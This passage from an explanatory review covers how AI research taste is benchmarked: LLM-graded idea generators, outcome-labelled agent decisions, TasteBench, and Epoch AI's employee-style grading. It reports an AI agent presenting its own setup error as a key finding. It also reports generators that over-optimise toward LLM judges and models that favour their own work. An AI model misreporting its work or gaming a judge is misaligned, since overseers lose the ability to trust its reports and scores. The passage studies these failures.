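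The evidence is also circular, because one language model's verdicts trained the generator and other language models graded it. If all of these models give high ratings to abstracts that announce an ambitious new framework, the generator will learn to write such abstracts and score well. The story-writing models showed that a high rating from another language model does not rule out over-optimisation. The trained model also won 54.2% of comparisons against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this result is just as hard to interpret because the same three models did the grading. The figure may be too low if models rate their own ideas more highly.

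Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. Asking researchers in each field to choose between the ideas without knowing their source would be a better test, and carrying out a random sample of them would be better still.

### Labels from finished work

AI agents leave complete records of what they do, so researchers can go back to a decision and see what came of it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, define taste as choosing the option with the higher expected outcome, given what the agent knows at the time. They looked for decisions in about 2,700 attempts at programming tasks and 1,100 attempts at AI research tasks, and found them in two ways:

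- **Parallel attempts.** Two attempts at the same task go the same way up to some point and then diverge, and only one succeeds. For example, both might test the same starting model, after which one changes its training data and the other its architecture.
- **Detours.** An agent tries one approach, sees it fail, and completes the task with another. The question stops just before the wrong turn.

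In both cases, a model reads the record up to the decision and chooses between the two options without seeing what happened next.

Comparing attempts that began in the same way rules out many other explanations for why one did better, but not all, because an agent can choose well and then do the work badly. Pan and colleagues therefore had several models read each full record and kept only the questions where all the models' judgements matched the label. They also discarded questions that every model could answer from the wording of the options alone. This left 502 of 4,657 candidates, 390 from engineering and 112 from research.

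Two people reviewed 100 of the questions. After seeing summaries of the outcomes, they agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 judgements where they had a clear preference. This shows that the labels match the records, but the better choice is much easier to see once the outcomes are known.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models, at 59.7%. Guessing would again score 25%, because a model has to be right in both orders. The score does not measure how often agents decide well in ordinary work, because the filters removed easy questions and every detour begins with a decision that an agent got wrong.

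Accuracy depended heavily on how soon the deciding evidence appeared. When a decisive fact was already visible, the models averaged 62.3%. When the better option became clear only after a completed check or more substantial work, they averaged 21.0%. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting made little difference, changing GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2.

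The models may lack foresight, or some outcomes may have been impossible to foresee. Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 40%. If each is tried once, A succeeds and B fails in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), while the reverse happens in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Among pairs with opposite outcomes, A therefore wins 36/52, or 69%. An agent with perfect taste, as Pan and colleagues define it, would always choose A and score only 69% on these pairs.

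Their filter probably removes some of these lucky wins, but the models that apply it already have access to the results. Restarting each attempt from the decision many times and counting how often each option succeeds would be more reliable. This is practical for a programming task, but a scientist can usually run a project only once.

Taste in this sense seems partly separate from general ability. Across 11 models, taste scores correlated at 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, so the test explains about 39% of the variation in taste scores. With so few models, the true correlation could be quite different.

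Pan and colleagues also showed that models can learn from these decisions. They told a teacher model which option had succeeded and trained a student model on the teacher's reasoning. The student then made better choices on new tasks and completed more programming tasks that it had not trained on. The programming result is stronger evidence than a vote by language models, because software either passes its tests or doesn't. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) applies a related approach to a single scientist's taste, which avoids assuming that a whole field shares one standard.

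Outcomes are most useful as labels when a task is short and has a clear score, but much safety research takes a long time and has no clear score. A method for detecting deception might work on every model available today and fail on a more capable one, so a good score now would not show that the research direction was right.

Even a clear score may not show what went wrong. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which agents tried to find a new machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best agent achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. The agents may have chosen poor ideas or tested good ones badly. The test also compared them with a single published success, and other people looking for a new technique at the time may have found nothing.

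### Keeping experts as the reference

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, accept only experts' verdicts as correct answers. Their benchmark, TasteBench, covers posters, branding, books and technical designs rather than research ideas, but its rules could apply to research too. Three experts choose the better of two items, using a written rubric with an instruction to ignore popularity. Developers may use clicks and likes to train a model or analyse its results, but never to decide which item is better, because people also click on things that are outrageous or that a recommendation system has shown them. The same rule would exclude citations as the correct answers in a test of research taste, and upvotes in a test of writing.

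So far, TasteBench scores have mostly reflected flaws in the benchmark. In a trial with 250 pairs, the better item came first 95.6% of the time, so a program could have reached that score by always choosing the first item. A program that looked for a telltale word in the file names scored 91.2%. Shuffling the items and renaming the files fixes both problems.

The third fault is harder to fix. The experts agreed unanimously on the branding, book and technical pairs, and all five models tested by Wu and colleagues judged every one of these pairs correctly, even after shuffling. The models' scores differed only on the visual pairs, where they ranged from about 84% to 91%. The trial therefore shows that models can recognise obvious differences in quality, but not that they share an expert's finer judgement. It also did not compare the experts' choices with clicks or likes, so Wu and colleagues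 have yet to test whether popularity is a poor substitute for expertise.

Learning from expert judgements would be at least as difficult in research. Pairs on which every expert agrees give reliable answers but tend to be easy, and experts often disagree about the decisions that require taste. If research experts differed as much as the raters in the earlier piano example, shared opinion would account for only half of the variance in the average of three experts' ratings. A larger panel would help show which disagreements are noise, but a narrow research topic may not have many more than three experts, and they may all belong to the same school of thought.

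### Grading AI like an employee

The research organisation Epoch AI graded models on its own work, so it did not have to define taste in general. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

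Epoch graded the results by hand against a rubric for each task, which listed the criteria it would use to judge an employee. The score is the share of those criteria that the work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

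In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, among newer models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the finding that no model met the employee standard applies only to the remaining tasks.

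An average of 82% may also understate the remaining work, because the missing items can be the hardest. In the first round, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that reads only titles and abstracts, like the one Tong and colleagues trained, would probably miss such a mistake. Their generator also stops at the stage where models already do fairly well.

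Hong found that the newer models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The models also preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standard, which includes some matters of house style. Another organisation might have minded less that Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic where Epoch's designer produced a simple one, but treating a setup error as a discovery would be a mistake at any organisation.

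The models' preference for their own work may help explain why they relied on first attempts, since a model that rates its draft above better work has little reason to revise it. This preference also makes them risky judges of AI research, because a generator could earn higher scores just by imitating the judge's work.
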